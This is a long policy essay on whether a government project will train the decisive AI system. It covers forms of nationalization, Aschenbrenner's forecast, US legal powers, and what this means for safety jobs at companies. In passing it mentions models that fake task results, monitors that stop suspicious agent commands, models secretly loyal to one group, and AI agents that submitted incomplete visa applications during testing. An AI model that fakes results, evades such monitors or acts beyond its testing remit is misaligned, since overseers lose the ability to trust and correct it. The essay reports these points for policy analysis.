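# Whether a government project will train the decisive AI system, and what that means for safety work at companies

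## What would it mean for a government to train the decisive AI system?

Private companies train the world's frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The few frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Several of these companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all intellectual work, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. Governments fund, buy and regulate AI, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, knew of no national government publicly running its own frontier project.

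In a state-led project, a government decides what to train, who trains it and under what rules, regardless of who owns the company. This is usually called nationalization, and it can be hard or soft. In hard nationalization, the government takes ownership of a company or its key assets. In soft nationalization, the company stays in private hands, but the government controls it through contracts, orders, access rights, security rules or a partial stake.

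### What a training run needs

A frontier training run is a months-long computation that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called model weights, as the model learns from data. The weights make up the finished model, and anyone with a copy can run or alter it. The run needs chips, electricity, data, skilled staff and methods that companies mostly keep secret.

Only a few companies supply the chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. American cloud companies then assemble the chips into data centres. Many steps in this chain have only one to three suppliers in the world, fewer than for any of the controlled goods in the nuclear trade (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). The scale is also hard to match. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023,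 took about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2 did in 2019. Belfield thought another jump of that size was possible by 2030, which would take tens of millions of top-end 2023 chips, five gigawatts of power (the output of the largest nuclear plants) and hundreds of billions of dollars in accumulated investment.

Electricity comes from utilities and from plants that the companies build or contract for, and both need government permits. Data come from the public web, publishers' licences, paid specialists and, increasingly, other models. A state can secure chips and power with money and legal authority, but staff and methods are harder to obtain. The knowledge of how to turn chips and power into a frontier model is contained in company code and held by a fairly small number of employees. A government that wants to lead a training run soon has to work through the companies or hire their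 people.

### The decisive system, if there is one

A decisive system would be the first AI powerful enough that its behaviour, or the choices of whoever controls it, could settle the long-run outcome. The idea usually rests on a feedback loop in which AI that can do AI research helps build its successor faster, so a lead of a few months might widen until nobody else can catch up.

If AGI is one more general-purpose technology, Bostrom notes, the natural default is several competing firms, which is also closer to the situation today. The opposing view is that AGI is so unusually risky that a front-runner needs room to slow down and test safeguards without a rival overtaking it, which makes a single developer more attractive. The industry has talked about both kinds of future. In October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about several routes that companies had discussed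 for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that its rivals run on.

If several comparable systems arrive close together, no single training run is decisive, and it matters less which organisation employs a given safety researcher. But the number of developers depends partly on political choices. A government that bans or absorbs its own project's competitors makes a single decisive system more likely, so the chances of a decisive system and of a state-led project are not independent.

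### Five powers inside one word

In November 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman had to explain a column that called for nationalizing the AI companies. Ackerman meant expropriation. Many readers had taken it for a bailout, as Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, complained. Specialists have a version of the same trouble. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* proposes to replace the word with narrower questions about custody of a system, authority over its release, access to it and the final say. For judging what happens to safety work, five powers are worth keeping apart:

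- Owning the company brings a claim on its profits and a vote on its board. It need not bring anything else: the US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel without taking over the running of it.
- Directing the training run means choosing its size, its data, the goals and limits that the model learns, and the moment to pause.
- Holding the weights means having physical and digital custody of the finished model.
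- Deciding on release means settling who outside the project gets access, and when. In 2026 the US government had access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 temporarily restricted, though it owned no part of the decision on paper.
- Deciding on use means settling what those with access may do. Anthropic's attempt to keep the US military from using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons was a fight over this power.

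A government can take any of these without the others. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a government could take only computing power. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the US president prioritise defence orders and direct the allocation of materials and services. The government might use it to claim so much computing power that nobody outside its project could train a frontier model. The companies' ownership would not change, but they could no longer compete. Whether the law permits this is contested.

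### Four forms of state-led project

Proposals and forecasts describe roughly four forms a government project could take. The powers in each would probably divide as follows, though contracts and statutes could change any entry.

| Form | Ownership | Training run | Weights | Release | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New government laboratory | State owns the laboratory; existing companies stay private | State | State | State | State |
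| Merger of companies | Shareholders, unless the state buys in | Merged company, under state licence | Merged company, under state security rules | Company, with a state veto | Company for civilian use, state for military use |
| One favoured company under defence contract | Shareholders | Company, with the state specifying what it orders | Company, with copies in secure government facilities | Company for commercial models, state for classified ones | Depends on the contract |
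| Project shared among allied states | Member states and investors | Contractor companies, on the project's orders | Member states | Member states, or the leading one | Member states, or the leading one |

A new government laboratory is at the far end of the range, and is what people usually mean by a Manhattan Project for AI. The state would hold all five powers over the new system, but that doesn't settle who within the state would exercise them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a board of technical experts with binding authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. Without such a body, a general, a cabinet secretary or the president could make those decisions. The laboratory would also start without the companies' unpublished methods, unless it hired or compelled the people who know them.

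A merger avoids that problem by keeping the companies' teams. Bostrom describes how this could work in the United States. The government makes it illegal to run a frontier project without a licence, gives the licence to one corporation, and waives the antitrust rules that would normally stop it from buying its competitors. The government could also press other countries to ban rival projects. Some companies have already committed to step aside and support a competing project under certain conditions, so part of a merger might be voluntary. The rest would be voluntary in name only, since a company that refused would have no licence to train. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024 that the leading American companies would end up inside one national project of roughly this kind.

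Merging Western AGI projects into one would change the conditions for safety work as well as who employs the people doing it. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* observes that competing projects have a reason to move fast and neglect safety, and that a single project removes the competition among Western developers. The effect on security is less clear, because a single project could put more resources into protecting its model weights but might also provoke larger and earlier attacks.

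The defence-contract form is the most familiar, because the United States already makes most of its advanced weapons this way. Shareholders own Lockheed Martin and Boeing, but Bostrom explains that the government controls them closely by being their main buyer, requiring security clearances, limiting the sharing of technology with foreigners, and stationing officials in their factories. An AI company under this arrangement would keep its laboratory, staff and shareholders, while the state would gain priority access, a say over security and the right to order particular systems. The Cairo Review considers an arrangement like this more likely in the United States than outright ownership. But the government would have less leverage as a buyer over a company with hundreds of millions of civilian customers.

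Sharing a project among allied states also divides the powers between governments. Belfield compared private, national and US-led allied projects on seven properties and ranked the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy. It ranked second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and the expected benefits depend on partners being able to restrain one another. But Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and only notify or consult its allies, whose real leverage would be the threat to withdraw their money, chips or talent.

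A much more detailed design gives the allies formal votes. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative sketch from a research organisation, proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their place in the chip supply chain. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project, and the project would hire one or more existing companies to do the development. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision. Releasing weights, deploying a model and deciding what goals it learns would each require a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States and the other members could each block the other. To stop any one country from taking the system, the project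 would encrypt the weights, split them among the founders and give each founder's leadership access to switches that shut down the data centres.

A multi-state laboratory is now planned, but on a far smaller scale. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative on 2 December 2026, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. A public consortium will be the shareholder of the non-profit laboratory, which will hire the researchers, choose the projects and allocate the computing time, so the states would own it without directing its training runs. The founders have not yet settled the licences for models and their weights. Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research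 lab*. The seven states are considering contributing 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. Industrial partners will add more, but Belfield's projection for a 2030 frontier run was in the tens of millions of chips, so the laboratory's announced resources are too small for it to train a decisive system.

### Safety work and the value of a company job

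Safety work covers research and practice meant to keep AI systems from causing catastrophe. Inside a frontier company it takes several forms:

- Alignment research tries to get a system to pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers intend. A team might train a model to admit that it failed a task, where earlier versions faked a result.
- Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, for instance to find activity that appears when the model gives an answer it has internally marked as false.
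- Evaluators test for dangerous abilities, for example by asking a model to break into a practice computer network. The leading US developers agreed at the White House in 2026 to embed outside evaluators in their laboratories, according to an opinion column, Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026).
- Monitoring teams build systems that catch bad behaviour in operation, such as a second model that reads an AI agent's commands and stops the suspicious ones.
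- Security staff protect the weights, for instance by making sure that no single employee can copy them.
- Internal rules tie a company's conduct to test results. OpenAI's safety framework, as Hastings-Woodhouse described it in 2025, required new evaluations at every doubling of effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in method.
- Limits on use govern customers. A company may write into a contract that the buyer cannot use its model for mass surveillance.

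Many people who do safety work choose an employer by a simple argument. A safety technique affects the long-run outcome only if somebody applies it to the decisive system, and people inside the organisation that trains that system are best placed to make sure this happens. So a researcher should join the company most likely to train that system, and perhaps accept some discomfort about its other conduct.

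The argument for doing safety work at a company assumes that a company will direct the training of the decisive system. If a state directs it instead, the value of the earlier work depends on how much of it would carry over to the state-led project. Under a defence contract, the same researchers might train the next model with the tools they had built, while their employer lost its say over military use. A new government laboratory might use the company's published papers and hire a few of its staff, but not adopt its internal rules. The value of a safety job at a company therefore depends on how likely each of these arrangements is, and on how much of the job's work would carry over into it.

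## Why do some people expect a state-led project, and do their arguments hold?

The best-known case for expecting one is Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence will decide military power, and a lead of a few months could settle a conflict.
2. Private companies cannot stop a determined foreign state from stealing their model weights and methods.
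3. No chief executive or company board should command such a weapon, and officials in Washington will not let one do so.
4. Once AI automates AI research, events will move so fast that somebody will have to make wartime decisions, which start-ups and regulators are badly placed to make.
5. The US government ignores a new threat for too long and then responds on an enormous scale, as it did with the atomic bomb and Covid.
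6. So the US government will take charge of building superintelligence, with a project under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028.

Aschenbrenner calls the main claim descriptive, meaning that the project is coming whether or not it turns out well. But most of the chapter explains why a government would be needed, and governments often fail to do what they have good reason to do. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the pattern of governments responding late but massively, and on officials coming to see superintelligence much as Aschenbrenner does.

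Aschenbrenner's forecast leaves the form of the project more open than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. He doesn't expect the army to employ the researchers, though it might. The government would more likely work with the laboratories as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture that includes the big cloud companies. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. After the most dangerous period, companies would return to civilian products, much as Boeing used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner. In this version the state directs the training run, holds the weights and controls military use, but existing shareholders can keep their shares in the companies.

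### Military importance

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the whole US arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s. His examples include hacking beyond human skill, new biological weapons, and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear deterrent before the country could respond.

If these arguments are right, a state has strong reasons to get the best models early, keep them from its rivals and stop companies from selling dangerous abilities to the public. A government can do much of that as a customer and a regulator. It needs to direct the training itself only if companies would otherwise build the wrong system or build it too slowly, and competition already pushes them to build very capable general models as fast as they can. By contrast, companies in 1942 had no civilian market for an atomic bomb, so the government had to direct its development.

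The idea of a decisive lead is also open to dispute. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* accepts that a leading developer might use self-improving AI to gain an overwhelming advantage, but proposes ways to prevent this. Outside overseers could watch how the leader trains and uses its models. A law could require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best. To limit how far competitors fall behind, the law could also require the leader to sell them the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.

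These measures would bind only companies under the same law, so they would not stop China from taking the lead, which is Aschenbrenner's greatest worry. Every extra copy of a near-frontier model would also give foreign spies another target. The measures also require a government strong enough to impose them on what might be the most powerful company in the country. Several companies could keep training models under such rules, but the state would have a lot of influence over whether those models were released.

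### Foreign spies

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone may be enough to bring the government in. Anyone who stole the weights would have the superintelligence, and a private company probably couldn't stop a Chinese intelligence service that had made the theft its top priority. Protecting the weights would require vetting and constantly monitoring staff, having them work in rooms built for classified material, limiting researchers' freedom to leave, and physically defending the data centres. He also thinks it fairly likely that the discovery of Chinese infiltration at the laboratories will help trigger the project.

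Some of these measures need a government's help, but they don't require there to be only one project. The US government could provide security for several companies, or it could set a very high standard and leave each company to meet it. The expected profits would give the companies good reason to do so. Research could also make strong protection cheaper. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* finds no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several projects, though its authors say they are not security experts.

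Still, an agency in charge of security can delay or stop a training run, because it decides which researchers get a clearance, which foreign employees have to go and whether a data centre is safe enough to hold the weights. The threat of espionage is therefore a good reason to expect a lot of soft nationalization, but a much weaker reason to expect officials to choose what a model learns.

### Command

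Aschenbrenner argues that private control of superintelligence is the radical option and state control the conservative one, comparing private control to giving Elon Musk final command of the US nuclear arsenal. A chief executive whose AI systems did most of the company's work might be able to overthrow the government without employees' help. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained governments, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested."

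One objection is that a government project would also concentrate power. With only one Western project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct, and it would be easier to train a model secretly loyal to one person or group. The project would also be closely tied to a single president. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* tentatively concludes that, for these reasons, centralization would do more harm than good.

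But this danger is mainly a reason to oppose the project, and a weaker reason to doubt that it will happen. The officials who decide whether the state should take command are among those who would gain from it. A danger to everybody else does not by itself give them a reason to hold back, though Congress, the courts, voters or the companies might resist them.

A better objection to the prediction is that officials can prevent a chief executive from having sole control of a decisive AI system without taking control themselves. For example, they could require outside approval before a company trains or releases a model, or put government representatives inside the company. Whether they would settle for this probably depends on how much they trust the company and how literally they take the comparison with nuclear weapons.

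### Speed

Aschenbrenner imagines a year in which the situation changes every week. Measurements of a model's alignment look ambiguous, and the project's leaders wonder whether to delay the next training run by three months. Then they learn from an intelligence report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. In this scenario, nobody could write a regulation in time to govern the decision about the delay.

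Bostrom sees nearly the same problem but reaches a different conclusion. He argues that if AI improves quickly, there won't be enough time to draft and vet rules, so a great deal would depend on the judgement and values of a few people in key positions, as it does on field commanders in a war. But he thinks the government could work closely with a company while leaving it privately owned. Senior officials and technical experts might meet regularly with the company's leaders, or an oversight board might monitor the company continuously.

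A state project might also be bad at AI research. The pace of research depends on thousands of small decisions about which data to collect, how to debug a failing training run, whom to promote and when to abandon an idea. A badly run organisation with ten times the budget could make less progress than a well-run one, and a single project would probably be less well run than the best of several competitors. Pooling the chips would speed up research, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

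Aschenbrenner concedes much of this. He expresses no confidence that a government project would be competent, and argues only that leaving superintelligence to start-ups is closer to "praying for the best". That may be a fair reply about which option is better. But the government's reputation for slow and clumsy management also affects whether a state-led project will happen, because it gives officials who want to win a race a reason to leave the people currently ahead in charge of the research.

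### The bomb and Covid

Aschenbrenner recalls despairing in late February 2020, when Covid was clearly about to overwhelm American hospitals and almost nobody took it seriously. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb project followed a similar course, but more slowly. Einstein's letter reached the president in 1939, officials delayed, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941.

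Both cases show that the US government can move from neglect to huge spending. They are weaker evidence that it would take over an existing industry. During the pandemic, the government paid private companies to develop and supply vaccines without taking over the companies. There was no commercial bomb industry to take over, whereas frontier AI already has investors, hundreds of millions of users and large companies built around it. Gibbons (2026) argues more generally in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

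The choice of cases matters too, because Aschenbrenner picked two in which the state eventually acted. Governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and had some success with missile technology, but their attempts to control cryptography failed. Code and mathematical ideas are easy to copy, and they make up much of what goes into a frontier model. The chips and data centres are more like the nuclear case, since they are large, expensive and hard to hide.

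### From involvement to a single project

Even if each premise makes some government involvement likely, that involvement may not grow until only one project is left, as *Should there be just one western AGI project?* argues in an appendix on whether centralization is inevitable. A common argument for centralization is that training runs will become too expensive for more than one developer. Rising costs would reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If building AGI costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies that split the market would take $125 billion each and make a profit. A third would cut each share to about $83 billion, and all three would lose money. So a second developer has a reason to enter as long as revenues are more than double the cost. Competition may also produce enough new ideas to justify the duplicated spending, and antitrust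 law discourages monopolies.

According to the appendix, the government will very likely want to be heavily involved for national security reasons. It can do that through defence contracts and partnerships with several companies, so heavy involvement doesn't have to lead to a single project. The appendix still describes centralization as plausible.

Hard nationalization faces further obstacles. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024, and Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion. The first three have built their AI laboratories into the rest of their business, so a government could not easily separate them. A takeover would also hurt millions of shareholders and break with decades of American policy that favours private competition. The government has milder options. It can restrict who a company sells to, ration its computing power, vet its staff, classify its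 research or buy some of its shares, and it can add these measures one at a time as its worries grow. On this view, the government would take full ownership only if these measures failed.

But a government that believed superintelligence was about to settle the balance of power would probably overcome these obstacles. It would find the money and the legal arguments, or impose controls so tight that formal ownership hardly mattered. So the disagreement is largely about what officials will come to believe, and when. Policymakers currently worry more about cyberattacks and competition with China than about superintelligence. If they take three to five years to reach the level of concern common among AI researchers, they will try many partial measures in the meantime, and how well those work will affect whether they go further.

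A government could also gain considerable control informally, without waiting for Congress. A few officials might visit each leading laboratory and politely ask to follow its progress. The company would probably agree, knowing that laws on the export of military technology could cause it trouble and that its offices and executives are within the government's reach. As the models improved, the officials could ask for early notice of training runs, perhaps, and later for a delay. National-security staff could begin this before most politicians took AGI seriously, because their job is to watch for shifts in the balance of power.

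Informal control is the best answer to the complaint that governments are too slow, because informal requests need no legislation and can grow more demanding within weeks. Its weak point is officials' lack of expertise, since a company can reassure people who don't understand its work. Several agencies might also each assume that another is paying attention, and officials could be well informed about a training run without directing it. Outsiders can't easily judge how much informal control already happens, because it leaves little public record.

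### Who wants a state-led project?

The most official endorsement came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The first recommendation in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and all twelve commissioners voted to approve the report. They wanted multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the top priority for defence supplies, for what those companies need. Despite the program's name, they did not call for a state laboratory or public ownership.

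The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, attacked the recommendation on the day it appeared for calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". One of the Commission's six public hearings that year dealt with current and emerging technologies, and the others covered subjects such as consumer products and the Middle East. A few months later, Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners and described a bipartisan appetite for beating China and little interest in regulating AI. Politicians with those priorities are more likely to fund companies than to direct their work.

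Some executives have talked about nationalization too. According to Futurism, Sam Altman said in early 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but thought this unlikely on the current trajectory. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, warned that nationalization would follow if the industry took away white-collar jobs while refusing to work with the military. Neither remark is strong evidence about what the government will do. Altman was stating a preference, and Karp, whose company sells to the military, was criticizing competitors.

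Karp's warning points to a cause of state control missing from Aschenbrenner's argument. Bostrom suggests that AGI companies could be easier to expropriate than defence contractors, which protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in important political districts. An AGI company might have enormous profits and few employees for its size, and the public might blame it for mass unemployment. That could make it a political target even if its models had no decisive military use.

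Demand for public ownership of AI companies already exists. Ackerman wants the American left to call for expropriating them, partly because they are embedding themselves in the security state. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake in the large AI companies, and that Trump administration officials have held early talks with companies about shares or profit-sharing. These plans are mostly about who benefits from AI and who has power over the companies. A government could carry out Sanders's proposal and still leave training decisions to the existing managers.

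Adam Thierer, who wrote the R Street Institute article, opposes both hard and soft nationalization. His main argument is that competition is how people discover which ideas work, and that officials with a stake in AI companies would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. He thinks broad taxes and generally applicable regulation would deal with the problems better. He also complains that the range of respectable opinion has shifted several times in a few years, with ideas such as nationalization returning after Anthropic described its Mythos model as too powerful for immediate release. That return is some evidence for Aschenbrenner's view that alarming models can change the politics quickly.

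Bostrom offers a more developed alternative, called open global investment. One or more AGI companies would sell shares around the world, under rules set by the host government. If the United States were the host, it would promise not to nationalize them, and the companies would use legal devices and data centres in several countries to make seizure harder. Foreign investors would have a reason to want the companies to succeed, whereas a US national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. The plan would make a government takeover less likely in ordinary conditions, but its protections would be most likely to fail in the kind of emergency that Aschenbrenner predicts, when a government might break its promises and compensate the shareholders later.

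### The predictions so far

Aschenbrenner attached dates to the main steps, so it is possible to check the early ones.

| Forecast made in 2024 | Date given | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI outcompetes people with doctorates at raw problem-solving | 2025 or 2026 | Right in at least some fields: in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, in a proof that a computer has checked |
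| Washington becomes sombre and debates a Manhattan Project for AGI | Around 2026 or 2027 | Partly right: there is alarm, but the loudest calls are for a pause or regulation |
| A government project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | No public sign of one |
| The "endgame" begins | 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due |
| An intelligence explosion is under way | 2028 or 2029 | Not yet due, though AI already speeds up AI research |
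| Superintelligence exists | By 2030 | Not yet due |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Aschenbrenner expected frightened politicians to ask how the United States could build superintelligence first, but some are asking how to stop anyone from building it. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. That response leads towards a very different kind of state control from a government project to build the technology.

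President Trump has chosen a middle course, a task force that gives advice on AI but does not train models. He launched the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, and it is meant to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on matters such as cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation might do (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Its members include the defence secretary. Putting an intelligence chief in charge fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that the national security state would get involved.

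Clayton has described the government's role as a "cop on the beat". In an interview covered by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton discussed an incident in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. Aschenbrenner had predicted that frightening demonstrations, such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own, would help bring about the government project. This incident was much milder, and officials responded by telling Anthropic to help repair the affected systems and by considering mandatory incident reports. Clayton also wanted companies to keep the government informed at each step without being held back, which is close to the informal monitoring described above.

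For now the companies are working under a voluntary accord from late September, which Trump calls morally binding. They have promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent board is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The task force's report is due at about the same time. None of these plans would let the government choose what the companies train, so a project could start in late 2026 only if policy changed suddenly or if the project has been kept secret so far.

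The forecast has not failed yet, since its window runs until the end of 2028. But it could also be judged too leniently. Aschenbrenner expects a government project "in some form" and allows for a contractor model, so a generous reader could count the current meetings, military contracts and security rules as its beginning. A stricter test is whether the government decides what goes into the next frontier training run. By that test, the technical forecasts have so far done better than the political one.

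### Could a state act in time?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

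Governments work slowly by comparison. The task force's 120 days are slightly longer than one doubling of time horizons. Congress has not created the programme that the Commission recommended two years ago. More than two years passed between Einstein's letter and the full-scale bomb effort. At the current rate, time horizons would grow more than a hundredfold in that time, from 27 hours to well over a year of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the rate will last that long, but if a government waits for proof, the important training run could happen before it acts.

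The government might also have an outdated picture of what the companies can do. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, and that the company had three internal models better than any available to the public. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers. Officials who want to know when to step in will need access like METR's, and people who can interpret what they find.

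Governments may have more time than METR's time horizons suggest. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, and that AI does much worse on the messy work inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some of the evidence. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person a few hours, which is perhaps a tenth of METR's highest figure. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing the code that serves models to users, and humans remained central to the research.

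Even so, the agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Naam is probably right that the benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice today, but OpenAI's figures are also rising quickly, so it isn't safe to assume that the government has many years.

The speed of progress affects which kind of state-led project is possible. A new government laboratory would probably take years to catch up, and a full merger would need rivals to agree. If AI reaches a decisive level within a year or two, the state would have little choice but to work through whichever companies were ahead, using contracts, emergency orders and its own people on site. Slower progress would leave time for a more ambitious project but give officials less reason to start one. A full national project is most likely between these extremes, if several years of progress alarm Congress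 enough to act before AI becomes decisive.

Aschenbrenner would prefer the government to step in a couple of years early, to improve security and get a merged laboratory working. He warns that a last-minute intervention would be chaotic. Stepping in late would also leave the state dependent on the companies' work. Officials who arrived in the middle of a decisive training run would inherit its code, tests and half-trained model, and would need many of the same staff to finish it.

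## How could the US take control, and how much do the US and China control already?

No US law sets out how the government may take over an AI company. A president who wanted to direct the decisive training run would have to combine powers that Congress wrote for steel, munitions and exports, or ask Congress for new ones. The existing powers apply fairly easily to chips and finished models, but they give the government much less control over staff and what a model learns.

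### Priority orders and rationed chips

Discussions of how the US could take control usually start with the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in early 2026. Under the act's first title, a federal agency can place a priority-rated order. A supplier that normally sells the item must accept the order and fill it before any unrated ones. The supplier also passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rated order for computing time could put a cloud company at the front of the queue for Nvidia's chips. The act protects suppliers from lawsuits by customers whose orders are delayed as a result. Wilfully refusing a rated order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

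The government still has to pay, and Commerce Department rules let a supplier refuse an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale or if the supplier does not supply the item. A supplier can also refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, which might describe an AI company's strongest internal models. A priority order therefore works better for getting a model already on sale than for getting a new one trained to officials' specifications. A company that already trains custom models for clients would have weaker grounds to refuse. The drafters had physical goods in mind, though, and it is hard to predict how a court would apply these rules to AI.

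Allocation goes further, because it lets the president decide who gets a scarce material. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to keep masks and gloves in the country. To ration AI chips across the civilian market, the president would first have to find that they are scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The president would also have to find that the government could not otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Frontier developers already compete for chips, so those findings would not be hard to make. They might let the government deny rival projects computing power, as Hastings-Woodhouse described.

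A less well-known part of the act lets competitors make voluntary agreements with some protection from antitrust law, which could help laboratories merge. Another lets the government keep a reserve of industry executives whom it can call into service.

Congress renews the Defense Production Act for short periods. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, and the act lapsed as recently as October and November 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse, but they can arguably place new rated orders under some existing contracts. The act was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. In August the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) drafted a stopgap funding law with a section extending the act, alongside sections extending other programmes to 11 December. The stopgap became law in early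 September and funds the government until that date, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. So the president's power to issue new priority orders probably expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

A House bill would extend the act for five years but let the president issue priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The new condition would be a modest obstacle, since presidents often declare national emergencies and Congress rarely stops them.

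### Contracts and secrecy

The US government could gain control over AI development through defence contracts, which companies sign voluntarily. A contract specifies what the company will build, how it will be tested, when it is due, who owns the results and whether officials can stop the work. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is enough to adapt existing models for military use but far too little to fund a frontier training run. If the government funded a frontier model from the start, it could use the contract to choose the model's data and goals. A company can decline such a contract, but may not be able to if it comes to depend on the government for power permits, chips or protection from spies.

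Classified contracts also bring secrecy rules, which the government cannot otherwise impose on most AI research. Under the executive order that governs classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if somebody produced it for the government, so they cannot simply declare a company's private training methods secret. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats weapon designs as secret as soon as anyone thinks of them, but Congress has passed no equivalent for AI. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies block the publication of a patent application, but AI companies mostly protect their methods by not publishing them.

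If a company's main training run became classified, officials would decide who was cleared to work on it and what the company could publish about it, even if the contract left every technical choice to the company.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US government has most clearly shown what it can do to a frontier model it does not own by using export controls. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).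 Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

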